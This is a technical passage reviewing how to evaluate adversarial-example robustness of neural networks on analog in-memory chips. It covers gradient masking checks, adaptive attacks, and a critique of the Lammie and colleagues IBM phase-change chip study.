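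Testing on more images doesn't reduce the variation between chips. On the five chips that Raghav and colleagues tested, average accuracy was between 0.84 and 2.18 points below the software model's. That range is almost ten times the largest standard deviation between runs on one chip, so any number of repeats on a single chip would have revealed little about the others.

Reprogramming a chip also changes its errors. Lammie and colleagues simulated fixed errors and run-to-run noise 1,000 times each, with both sized to reduce accuracy by the same amount on average. Accuracy varied more between simulations when the errors were fixed. Repeated runs can't measure this variation if the chip is programmed only once.

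For a claim about a product line, the sample size is the number of chips. Suppose five chips have robust accuracies of 41%, 43%, 44%, 46% and 51%. The average is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±5 points, no matter how many images the tester used on each chip.

Results also change from day to day. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) points out that the noise in real analog hardware can change over time, and that a network may lose accuracy when the noise no longer matches the noise it was trained for. In the drift simulations by Lammie and colleagues described earlier, the attack success rate tended to fall along with ordinary accuracy, so a tester who looked only at the success rate could wrongly conclude that the chip was becoming more robust as it aged.

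The order of the inputs matters for the same reason. A tester who ran all the clean images just after programming and all the attacked ones a day later would blame the attack for accuracy that the device had lost to drift. Lammie and colleagues avoided this by running each attacked image alongside its original. To also measure the effect of noise, the tester can run each clean image once, then run the attacked version and a second clean copy in random order.

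### What a report must state

Carlini and colleagues ask for a precise threat model, accuracy without an attack, results over a range of budgets, and full details of the attacks. Adapted to physical hardware, the list becomes:

- **Attacker:** what the attacker knows about the network and the device, whether they see scores or only labels, how many queries they may make, and what counts as success.
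- **Budget:** how the tester measures the change to the input, and the results at several budgets, including some large enough for the attack to succeed on every image.
- **Source and target:** for every score, which model or device the attacker used to build the inputs and which one classified them.
- **Training:** which simulated errors or adversarial examples the training included, for how many epochs, and the results on each rung of the ladder.
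- **Device:** the design, the precision of its converters, the number of chips, how often the tester programmed each one, the time since programming and the temperature.
- **Attacks:** the software version, loss, number of steps, step size, restarts, runs averaged per step, and any approximate derivatives.
- **Images:** how many the tester used, how they chose them, and whether every rung received the same ones.
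- **Scores:** accuracy without an attack, robust accuracy, the success rate with its definition, the four counts, and the error rate on a second clean run.
- **Combined result:** the share of images that survived every attack. If two attacks each fool the device on 40% of images, together they may fool it on anything from 40% to 80%.
- **Uncertainty:** confidence intervals, with separate figures for variation between images, runs, programmings, chips and days.
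- **Order:** when the clean and attacked inputs ran, and whether the tester interleaved them.
- **Materials:** the code, the trained weights, the adversarial images and the device's raw outputs, so that people without the chip can at least check the scoring.

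## Checking whether the device is robust or the attack has failed

Even a complete report can be wrong if the attack behind it was too weak. When an attack fails on an image, either there is no adversarial example within the budget or the attack missed one, and both cases give the same score. A common reason for a miss is gradient masking, in which the gradients don't lead the attacker to the adversarial examples.

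### Defences that only hid their gradients

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network. According to their paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, seven of the nine relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the rest. The other two defences, which didn't hide their gradients, used adversarial training and kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

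The paper describes three ways in which a defence can spoil its gradients, two of which also occur in hardware. Gradients can be missing or wrong because a step has no useful derivative, as with converter rounding. They can be random, as with read noise. They can also vanish or explode in a very long computation, for example when a defence repeatedly feeds its output back into its input to clean up an image. In that case, the attacker can restrict the search to images that the cleaning loop would leave unchanged, and then skip the loop when computing gradients.

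### Six checks and their warning signs

Carlini and colleagues turned the experience of many failed evaluations into a checklist. A tester can run its main checks on an attack in this order:

1. **Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.** With ε = 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other image, so no useful classifier can resist. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is failing. Accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change.
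2. **Double the number of steps.** Accuracy under attack should barely change. If it falls, the shorter attack hadn't finished. If it rises, the attack is probably losing adversarial examples that it had already found. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, gradient attacks usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but some networks have needed a million.
3. **Compare PGD with FGSM.** PGD should fool more images. If FGSM does better, as it did against the approximate multiplier of Guesmi and colleagues, PGD has probably become stuck.
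4. **Compare gradient attacks with black-box attacks.** Square Attack, an attack that sees only labels, and a transfer attack should all fool fewer images than PGD does. The tester should compare them image by image, since similar averages can hide images that only the weaker attack fools.
5. **Try random changes.** The tester draws at least 10,000 random changes within the budget for each image. If one of them fools the network where PGD failed, PGD needs improving.
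6. **Freeze the randomness.** This check is for cases where someone credits noise with the robustness. A simulator draws the noise once and reuses it on every run, and the attack should then succeed. If it still fails, it has some other fault. The tester then restores the noise in stages, and the success rate should start to fall.

The fourth check requires the two attacks being compared to have equal budgets. A black-box attack reduced the accuracy of Roy and colleagues' crossbar to 1.27%, while a PGD attack reduced it to 1.87%. The black-box attack had twice the budget, so the comparison doesn't show masking.

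Random outputs can also trigger the fifth check by accident. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested random changes to images on a classifier that draws random numbers each time it labels an image. Its accuracy on MNIST fell below 50% after a few thousand tries per image. The classifier's own randomness caused the drop. It mislabelled ordinary test images on 5% to 10% of runs, so enough repetition would have produced an error even without changes to the image.

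Their final attack on this classifier produced images that each fooled it about 90% of the time. To find out whether a weak attack explained the remaining 10%, they fixed the random seed, which didn't change the classifier's ordinary accuracy. A PGD attack then succeeded on every image, so the failures had come from the classifier's random noise.

### Why passing the checks is not proof

Carlini and colleagues expect that some useless defences would pass every item on their list, and they note that some of the strongest known defences fail at least one.

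*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a defence that shows none of five warning signs from the 2018 study but isn't robust. Several papers had argued that their defences didn't depend on masking because they showed none of these signs. The signs cover the checks above, except for doubling the steps and freezing the noise.

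Parametric noise injection, for example, adds Gaussian noise inside the network on every run and learns the noise's strength during training. One version adds the noise to the weights, which makes it a fairly close software counterpart of a crossbar's read noise. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without this noise. The table gives accuracy in percent at ε = 4/255. PGD took 10 steps with five restarts, and the averaged attacks used 25 gradients per step.

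| Network | No attack | FGSM | FGSM, averaged | PGD | PGD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12 | 61.72 | – | 50.94 | – |
| With noise in the weights | 82.02 | 71.24 | 60.64 | 60.60 | 44.50 |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add almost 10 points of robustness, but with averaging, the noisy network is more than six points worse than the one without noise. The same reversal occurred for all 16 noisy networks in the study, across two architectures, two budgets and several ways of adding the noise, although for some the final gap was only one or two points.

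The researchers relied on the defence's original paper for its clean result on the checklist and didn't rerun the whole list on their own networks. Their table does confirm one item, since PGD beats FGSM on the noisy network.

A likely explanation is that noise weakens the attack but doesn't stop it from working. Noisy gradients still point in roughly the right direction, so PGD beats FGSM and random changes, and it gets stronger as the budget grows. PGD also beats black-box attacks, because noise hinders those too; Carlini and colleagues say they do badly on randomised models. The checks mostly catch attacks that fail badly, and an attack that misses a fifth of the adversarial examples can pass every check. An analog chip with moderate read noise could easily produce this result.

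A deterministic defence can also cause masking. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested a defence that compresses the image by discarding half of its frequency content, always in the same way. A VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 kept up to 50% accuracy against an attacker who ignored the compression. Accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker computed gradients through the compression.

They also found that the kind of disturbance hardly mattered against an attacker unaware of it. Minimum-change attacks had reduced the undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0%. Coarser colours, compression and random noise each restored it to about 85% at their best strength. Any hardware that slightly distorts its input might therefore look like a good defence in such a test.

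The attacker didn't need to know which disturbance the network used. Images built to survive one kind of random noise reduced accuracy to 3.05% for the compression defence and to 23.35% for a defence that reduces the number of colours. An attacker who knows only that a device is imprecise could try the same approach by pushing each image well past the ideal model's decision boundary.

### Attacks tailored to the target

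When checks raise doubts, or when a robustness claim matters enough, the next step is to design an adaptive attack, meaning one built for the particular system. Tramèr and colleagues did this for 13 defences from leading conferences. Nearly all the original papers had tested attacks that were meant to be adaptive, but the new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence without using new techniques. The earlier attacks had usually fallen short because the testers reused one designed for another defence.

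The researchers began each case by reading the paper and code and guessing which component was stopping the attack. They then built the simplest attack that dealt with that component, looked at how it failed, and revised it. They also made sure that a higher loss always meant a better attack. Some earlier evaluations had used losses that could reach their maximum on an image the system still handled correctly, so even a perfect search would have failed.

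One defence combined several networks through an error-correcting code and was claimed to reach 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Its paper also reported nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, which fails the first check. The paper nevertheless cited the steep early drop in accuracy as evidence against masking. The implementation passed the scores through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the chain and changing the loss reduced accuracy to below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when the attack also targeted each wrong class in turn, restarted five times and kept any successful input it found along the way.

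Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, creates a problem similar to one that hardware can cause. It keeps only the largest values in each layer (the top tenth in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the loss can jump abruptly, and the gradient doesn't capture these jumps. An adversarially trained network with this defence had a claimed accuracy of 50.0% at 8/255.

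Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step, which smooths out the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training alone normally achieves. The network was deterministic, so the averaging was over changes to the input, not device noise. The method might also help against the plateaus that coarse converter rounding creates. But 100 steps with 20,000 gradients each take two million runs per image, or 33 minutes at one millisecond per run, so a tester would normally do this on an emulation of the chip.

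The researchers concluded in 2020 that tailored attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. *AutoAdvExBench*, the 2025 benchmark described earlier, now measures how well language models can carry out such attacks. An automated attacker can suggest attacks that a human tester overlooked, but when it finds nothing, the tester still needs the same checks to tell whether the device is robust or the attack has failed.

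### Looking inside a failed attack

Comparing final accuracies shows that an attack went wrong, but often doesn't show why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes how to look for six faults by recording what happens during the attack. The last column of the table adapts these indicators to an analog chip.

| Fault | How to detect it | Usual remedy | On an analog chip |
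|---|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use an approximate derivative | Inspect the software that does the backward pass |
| Unstable loss | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the gradient | Rerun the unchanged image too, since read noise alone may cause this |
| Lost success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one | Keep the best point | Rerun that point to make sure noise didn't cause the error |
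| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or longer ones | Use the loss averaged over several runs |
| Failed transfer | The example fools the substitute but not the target | Include the target's missing parts in the attack | Use a hardware-aware attack |
| Failure without a budget | The attack fails even when it may change the image without limit | Change the loss | Average over noise, then proceed as usual |

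Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators and remedies to seven defences, using 100 images for each. One defence compresses images with JPEG before classifying them, and the team tested it on a network with an extra layer that distorts its scores. Attacks built on the undefended network left accuracy at 74%, and Auto-PGD left it at 51% or 70%, depending on its loss. The failed-transfer indicator fired for each of these attacks, on 62% to 85% of the images. With approximate derivatives for the compression and the distorting layer, PGD reduced accuracy to 1%. This case is the closest software parallel to an attack that works on the ideal model and fails on a crossbar.

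The lost-success fault was common. At the time of the study, the PGD code in the four most popular attack libraries returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had succeeded. AutoAttack had a related flaw. If it found no adversarial example, it returned the original image. A tester who built examples on the ideal model and then ran them on a chip would have sent it some unaltered images and counted them as failed attacks. Checking how much each image has changed before running it would catch this.

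The indicators gave no warning for an undefended network, whose accuracy fell to 0%, or for an adversarially trained one, which kept 48%. They flagged six other published defences, because attacks with no limit on the perturbation budget failed on two to ten of the ten images tried. Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable, but they didn't find a stronger attack on the six networks, and an attack that fails at huge budgets may still work well at 8/255. If this indicator gives a warning, it makes sense to try another loss rather than discard the result.

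### Planting an adversarial example

All these tests share a weakness, which is that the tester doesn't know whether there was anything for the attack to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, get around this by changing the network so that every tested image certainly has an adversarial example. They do the following for each image:

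1. Draw random points well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit.
2. Run all of them through the network, and record the values that enter the last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has only two classes, and train it to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the outer points in the other.
4. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly. Every outer point is then an adversarial example for the original image. If the separation isn't perfect, skip the image.
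5. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original ones, because unusually large or small scores can themselves mask gradients.
6. Run the original attack, unchanged, on the altered network and record whether it finds any adversarial example.
7. Try about as many random points as the attack had queries, to see how hard the problem was.

A good attack should succeed on nearly every image. If it finds an adversarial example for only 60 of 100 images, it has missed 40 that certainly had one, and its results on the original network can't be trusted. If random points succeed just as often as the attack, the problem was too easy for the tester to learn much from it.

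Zimmermann and colleagues ran this test on the evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the test, so it separates good attacks from bad ones.

Failing the test shows that the evidence for a defence is weak, though the defence itself may still be robust. Passing doesn't prove robustness, since the planted examples may be easier to find than the natural ones. But the test changes only the last layer, so any rounding or noise in the earlier layers hinders the attack as much as it did before.

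This makes the test attractive for hardware. A tester who can read the values entering the chip's last layer can run the new two-class layer in software without changing the chip. Reprogramming the last layer on the chip for every image would also work, but it would be slow and introduce new programming errors. The tester must also account for read noise, because a planted example has to be misclassified reliably. They can record each point several times, train the new layer on all the recordings, and keep only images whose outer points are classified into the second class on almost every new run.

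### What a physical device rules out

Some of these tests require conditions that only software can provide. The table lists the main obstacles to running them on an analog chip and what a tester can do instead.

| Test | Obstacle | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the randomness | Nobody can switch off read noise | Freeze it in the simulator, and on the chip increase the number of runs averaged per step until accuracy stops falling |
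| Attacking with exact gradients | The chip has no backward pass, and its weights are only estimates | Compare the loss change that the gradient predicts with the measured one |
| Doubling the steps | The chip drifts between the short attack and the long one | Alternate the two attacks image by image, then rerun all the results together |
| Comparing attacks image by image | Noise can make either attack seem to win | Run each finished image many times and compare error rates |
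| Very long searches | Too many runs | Search thoroughly on a few images, and on the simulator for the rest |

Running time can be a severe obstacle on physical hardware. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about 100 images. At 300,000 changes per image, the test needs 30 million runs, which take a little over eight hours at one millisecond per run and almost five weeks at 0.1 seconds. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries for a single image.

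Random search on a noisy chip also needs a control, because the search takes many runs and noise alone will cause errors in some of them. The tester should run the unaltered image the same number of times and look for a clear difference in error rate.

An easier safeguard, recommended by Carlini and colleagues, is to try any new attack on models known to be insecure. For a device, the tester can load an ordinary network, trained without adversarial examples, onto the same chip and attack it in the same way. A budget of 8/255 should bring its accuracy close to zero, as a quarter of that budget did on Roy and colleagues' most nonideal simulated crossbar. If the ordinary network keeps 30% accuracy on the real chip, the most likely explanation is a fault in the attack, which the tester should fix before measuring anything else.

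This control is less specific than planting an adversarial example, because the network that ought to fail may not mask its gradients the way the tested network does. But a tester who can't read the chip's internal signals can still use it, as long as they can program the chip and see its outputs. A tester who can neither read the internal signals nor program the chip can use only black-box attacks, transfer attacks and random changes. If those fail, the resulting accuracy is only an upper limit on the device's robustness, and the tester should report which checks they couldn't run.

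## A complete evaluation examined: IBM's phase-change memory chip

Very few researchers have attacked a neural network running on a physical analog chip. Lammie and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to test on such a chip whether analog in-memory computing makes a network harder to fool. They released a preprint in November 2024 and published the work in *Nature Communications* in February 2025. They conclude that the chip's noise is an effective defence that adds no overhead. The chip was harder to fool than digital versions of the network under the attacks they ran, but their experiments don't show how much of that advantage would survive a stronger attack.

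### The chip and its network

IBM's HERMES Project Chip is 12 mm square and has 64 cores. Each core contains a crossbar of 256 × 256 cells, so the chip can hold 4,194,304 weights. Each cell has four phase-change devices, two for positive weights and two for negative ones.

In *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022) write a weight by sending a current pulse, reading the conductance back and adjusting the next pulse in proportion to the error. They stop when the error is small enough or after 30 tries.

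They also separated the error that wrongly programmed weights would explain from the rest, which includes read noise, converter nonlinearity and wire resistance. With one device per weight, wrong weights accounted for nearly all the error. With up to two devices per weight, the error from wrong weights shrank and the rest became noticeable. The chip was then about as precise as a digital chip with 3-bit to 4-bit weights. Much of this chip's error is therefore fixed at programming, and an attacker with enough access can measure it.

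Le Gallo and colleagues trained a nine-layer ResNet for the chip. On CIFAR-10, it scored 93.67% in software and 92.81% on the chip, a loss of 0.86 points. Lammie and colleagues trained the same type of network differently, and theirs lost 4.11 points between the original software version and the chip. They also found that noise strong enough to reduce accuracy more gave more protection, so a network better prepared for the chip might have gained less protection from the chip's noise.

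### Five platforms and three attacks

Lammie and colleagues first trained their network in floating point, then retrained it with simulated weight noise. They attacked it on five platforms, which nearly match the comparison ladder described earlier.

| Platform | Accuracy without attack | Where they built the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, floating point | 88.42% | On the same platform |
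| Retrained network, floating point | 87.80% | On the same platform |
| Simulated digital chip, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | 86.56% | On the same platform |
| Simulator of the analog chip | 84.85% | On the same platform |
| Analog chip | 84.31% | On the simulator |

The researchers used PGD, Square Attack and the one-pixel attack, which changed up to three pixels in at least one test. For each attack, they varied the number of steps and the size of the change. They inspected altered images by eye and stopped raising these settings at the point where the correct label would have changed. They scored the results by attack success rate, which leaves out images that a platform misclassifies without an attack.

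The original network was the easiest to fool, followed by the retrained network and the digital chip. The analog chip and its simulator were the hardest, and attacks succeeded on them at similar rates. The preprint plots the success rates as curves but has no table of their values.

This design separates the effect of retraining from that of the hardware. Two of the three attacks use no gradients, so useless gradients can't explain the whole result. Noise can still weaken those two attacks, because it may lead them to keep changes that only seemed to help.

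The choice of score could explain part of the chip's advantage under weak attacks. Without an attack, the chip's accuracy was 3.49 percentage points lower than the retrained network's in software. If all the chip's extra mistakes fell on images on which an attack would have succeeded in software, a success rate of 20% in software would become 16.7% on the chip, even though the chip offered no protection. A rate of 85% would fall only to 84.4%.

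### Fixed errors protected as well as changing ones

To find out why the chip was harder to fool, Lammie and colleagues changed their simulator to include only one source of random error at a time. They added this noise either to the weights or to the output of each crossbar, and either drew it once or redrew it as the network ran. An automated search then found how strong each kind of noise had to be to lower accuracy by a chosen amount. The table gives the standard deviations of the noise, taken from the supplement. Weight noise and output noise are on different scales, so the useful comparison is between fixed and redrawn noise of the same kind.

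| Accuracy lost (points) | Weight noise, fixed | Weight noise, redrawn | Output noise, fixed | Output noise, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.084 | 0.076 | 0.279 | 0.285 |
| 2.5 | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.351 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.125 | 0.389 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 0.166 | 0.164 | 0.470 | 0.493 |
| 20 | 0.252 | 0.240 | 0.631 | 0.665 |

The researchers used PGD to attack the versions that had lost five points of accuracy. Output noise protected the network more than weight noise did, but whether the noise was fixed or redrawn made no difference.

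They repeated the comparison of weight and output noise with all three attacks, using redrawn noise. On average, the version with only output noise was the hardest to fool and the version with only weight noise was the easiest. The real chip and the full simulator fell in between. When they mixed the two kinds of noise and kept the accuracy loss near five points, attacks succeeded more often as the share of weight noise grew.

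Lammie and colleagues suggest that output noise protects better because its size doesn't depend on the input, while the effect of a wrong weight grows with the input it multiplies. They conclude that this dependence matters and that the location of the noise hardly does. But their experiment can't separate the two, because the noise in the weights always depended on the input and the noise at the outputs never did. One way to test the explanation would be to add output noise that grows with the input.

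The protection seen in these simulations doesn't require noise that changes from run to run. A simulated chip whose only noise is fixed gives the same output every time, yet it was just as hard to fool with PGD as one with changing noise. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that randomness protects the chip. The preprint's opening figure illustrates that idea with an altered stop sign, which a deterministic processor misclassifies and a random one classifies correctly.

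It is less clear what fixed errors did instead. They may have moved the decision boundary further from some images, which would be real robustness. They may also have made the attack fail, if the attacker built the inputs on one set of errors and tested them on another. The preprint says the simulator draws fixed errors only once, but not whether each of the ten repetitions used a new draw and, if so, a new attack.

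Equal success rates also don't prove that fixed and changing noise work in the same way. Changing noise can lower the success rate by spoiling the attacker's gradients, but it can also raise the rate by causing mistakes of its own. A test that averaged gradients over many runs could show whether those two effects canceled out.

The noise study also shows why a simulator that predicts accuracy may not predict robustness. Le Gallo and colleagues nearly reproduced their chip's accuracy by simulating only weight errors and 8-bit rounding. Lammie and colleagues found that a simulator with only weight noise was easier to fool than the chip, even though they had given it enough noise to make it slightly less accurate than the chip.

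### Attacking the chip through the chip

In the main comparison, the attacker knew the chip's typical errors but not its actual ones. Lammie and colleagues then ran hardware-in-the-loop versions of PGD and the one-pixel attack. For PGD, they estimated the weights in each crossbar from 2,000 multiplications and took the layer inputs and scores from the chip. The one-pixel attack used only the chip's scores and labels. They didn't run a hardware-in-the-loop version of Square Attack.

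Both attacks fooled the chip more often than the versions built on the simulator had, so the main comparison had overstated the chip's robustness. But attacks built and tested on the simulated digital chip succeeded even more often, and Lammie and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that the analog chip resists even an attacker with full access.

Part of that gap may exist because the attacker had less accurate information about the analog chip. On the digital platform, the attacker knew every weight, and the same image always gave the same result. On the analog chip, the attacker had only estimated weights and noisy measurements, and the noise can mislead both PGD and the one-pixel attack.

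Roy and colleagues had found that a simulated crossbar lost most of its advantage once the attacker used it, but their simulator had no read noise, so the attacker would have learned nothing new by repeating a run. On a real chip, read noise makes the gradient from a single run less reliable, so more of the advantage should remain, even if the noise only slows the attack down.

The hardware-in-the-loop tests used only 1,000 images, 100 from each class. At the chip's usual accuracy, about 843 of them would count towards the success rate, so a rate near 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of ±3.4 points. Lammie and colleagues used the same 1,000 images in all the related tests, so a paired comparison between platforms would be more precise than this interval.

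### Drift and larger networks

Everything beyond the CIFAR-10 tests was simulated. In the drift simulation, accuracy fell from 87.06% to 80.87% over a week, and attacks succeeded less often, with the largest change during the first day. (The starting accuracy is more than two points above the simulator's 84.85% in the main comparison, and the preprint doesn't explain the difference.) Lammie and colleagues describe the drop in attack success as robustness that tends to increase with time.

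But the success rate can fall even if no more images survive the attack. If it was 60% just after programming, it would have to fall to 56.9% after a week for robust accuracy to stay the same.

The supplement also covers a harder image task, with photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species. A larger network scored 60.09% in its original form and 57.66% on the analog simulator. The platforms ranked in a similar order to that on CIFAR-10, and the analog simulator was again the hardest to fool under all three attacks.

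The last network was RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, some 30 times as many weights as the chip can hold. It had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was 86.20% for the original, 85.72% after retraining, 82.69% on the digital platform and 81.96% on the analog simulator. The attack used gradients to search for replacement words, with a penalty for changing the meaning. Over a range of settings, it succeeded less often on the analog simulator than on the other platforms.

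Such a result is harder to interpret for text, because swapping a word can change the correct answer. In one of the supplement's examples, the attack turns a question about visiting historic sights, museums and art galleries into "Dodo want go see see sights and tour traditional, movie?." The original question matched a second sentence about historic places and museums, but the altered one doesn't. Another example replaces only the word "no", which had made the two sentences contradict each other. A model that changes its answer in either case may not have made a mistake, but the change would still count as one in the success rate.

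The result also depends on how well the simulator represents noise in a language model. *Attention Under Attack* (Rahman and Qian, 2026) studied analog noise in such models without adversarial attacks. The attention layers, which set how much each word draws on the others, were the most sensitive, and noise did more damage in higher layers. A simulator with the wrong amount of noise in the attention layers could therefore give a misleading result. RoBERTa was too large for Lammie and colleagues to check the simulation against their chip.

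### Where the attacks could have been stronger

The most important omission is that the preprint doesn't describe averaging each gradient over repeated runs to reduce noise, either on the chip or on the simulator. This may matter less than it seems for the hardware-in-the-loop attack, because estimating the weights from 2,000 multiplications already averages out much of their read noise. However, the layer inputs and scores still came from noisy runs. Comparing the signs of two gradients for the same image would show whether the attack needed more runs.

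In Popovic and colleagues' experiments, random noise in a network's weights appeared to improve robustness, but it reduced robustness when the attack used averaging. The analog chip may behave differently because its noise has other sources and sizes, but testing this would require an attack with averaging.

Lammie and colleagues ran the image attacks from a public software library, varying two settings and leaving the rest at their defaults. They identify the exact version of the code, so readers can look up the defaults. But defaults are rarely the best choice for a particular target, and the preprint reports no checks that the attacks had converged. One PGD setting in the supplement is two steps with ε = 2, with no unit given, so it is hard to compare with the usual budget of 8/255.

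The way they summarise the results may also favour noisy hardware. For each attack, they had a grid of success rates, with the number of steps on one axis and the size of the change on the other. To compare platforms, they plotted the success rates along a line from the weakest corner of the grid to the strongest.

Suppose a grid covers one to ten attack steps and budgets from 1/255 to 10/255. Along the diagonal line, the attacker gets two steps at 2/255 and ten steps only at 10/255. If noisy gradients make PGD need ten steps to fool an analog chip at 2/255, the chip appears robust at that budget because the attack stopped after two. A fairer comparison would use the highest success rate at each budget, regardless of the number of steps.

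The table covers the other main parts of a sound evaluation.

| Step | What Lammie and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Separate training from hardware | Yes, with the retrained network in floating point |
| Build a new attack for each platform | Yes, although only two of the three attacks used the analog chip itself |
| Guard against drift during the test | Yes, by alternating attacked images with the originals |
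| Repeat noisy tests | Yes, ten times, with means and standard deviations |
| Measure how often noise alone changes a correct answer | Not described |
| Raise the budget until every attack succeeds | No, they stopped where a person would change the label |
| Include an adversarially trained network | No |
| Test several chips | No, only one |
| Release the code and data | On request |

Stopping at the perturbation size where the correct label changes is reasonable when measuring robustness, because larger perturbations no longer give valid adversarial examples. Larger budgets would still have been useful for checking the attack.

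All five platforms ran networks with no deliberate defence such as adversarial training, so the results also can't show how the chip compares with one. Lammie and colleagues say adversarial training requires too much computation for practical use, but RobustBench has many adversarially trained models, which suggests that it is practical at least for image classifiers. The team could have loaded one of these models onto the chip and checked whether the noise still helped.

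### The case that such attacks are impractical

Lammie and colleagues acknowledge that dedicated defences may work better than the chip's noise, but point out that those defences need extra resources or changes to training, while the noise is there anyway. They also argue that few attackers could do what they did. Even an attack that needs only output scores requires considerable knowledge of the hardware, the necessary signals may be out of reach, and a realistic simulator takes a long time to build. An attacker who manages all this gets inputs that suit one chip and are little use against thousands of others.

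The argument about access is reasonable for the strongest version of PGD, which used the inputs to every layer, but the argument about the time attacks take may weaken as the hardware improves. In Le Gallo and colleagues' experiments, the chip took only 1.52 microseconds to process one input to a deep layer of their network (a convolutional layer receives many such inputs per image), but a separate component on the test board carried results from each layer to the next. They planned to move that step onto the chip in later designs. Faster chips would make attacks faster, including those that average over many runs.

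The claim that attacks don't transfer from chip to chip is weaker, and the main comparison gives a reason to doubt it. The adversarial inputs in that comparison came from a simulator with typical errors, not from measurements of one chip's programmed weights, yet they fooled the real chip about as often as they fooled the simulator. Other chips of the same design would probably be vulnerable too. Running the attack on the chip itself was more successful, and only that extra success could depend on the chip's particular errors. Measuring how much of it transfers would require a second chip.

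Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as engineers make analog chips more precise. They suggest that designers could keep some output noise, or add it on purpose, and accept a small loss of accuracy. Their results give no reason to vary the noise from run to run, since fixed noise protected the network just as well. Varying it would also give an attacker a new chance with each repeated submission.

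### Later tests on hardware

No other group seems to have repeated the experiment on an analog in-memory chip. In a dissertation on the security of analog, neuromorphic and other unconventional processors, Sapui (2025) found that robustness to noise did not carry over to targeted physical attacks. Those attacks exploit the hardware instead of changing the network's input, so the finding neither confirms nor contradicts the results for adversarial examples. It does show that treating noise tolerance as a general form of security is risky.

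The closest recent test of whether attacks transfer from a simulator to a physical device used a quantum processor. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) built FGSM examples on a simulated quantum classifier and ran them on IBM's Fez processor. It compared simulated and measured success at six budgets across two versions of the classifier and found no measurable loss in transfer. In the main experiment, the processor classified all 50 unaltered samples correctly, so the researchers could attribute every error under attack to the altered input. With only 50 samples, however, the confidence interval for a success rate near 50% is about ±14 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss.
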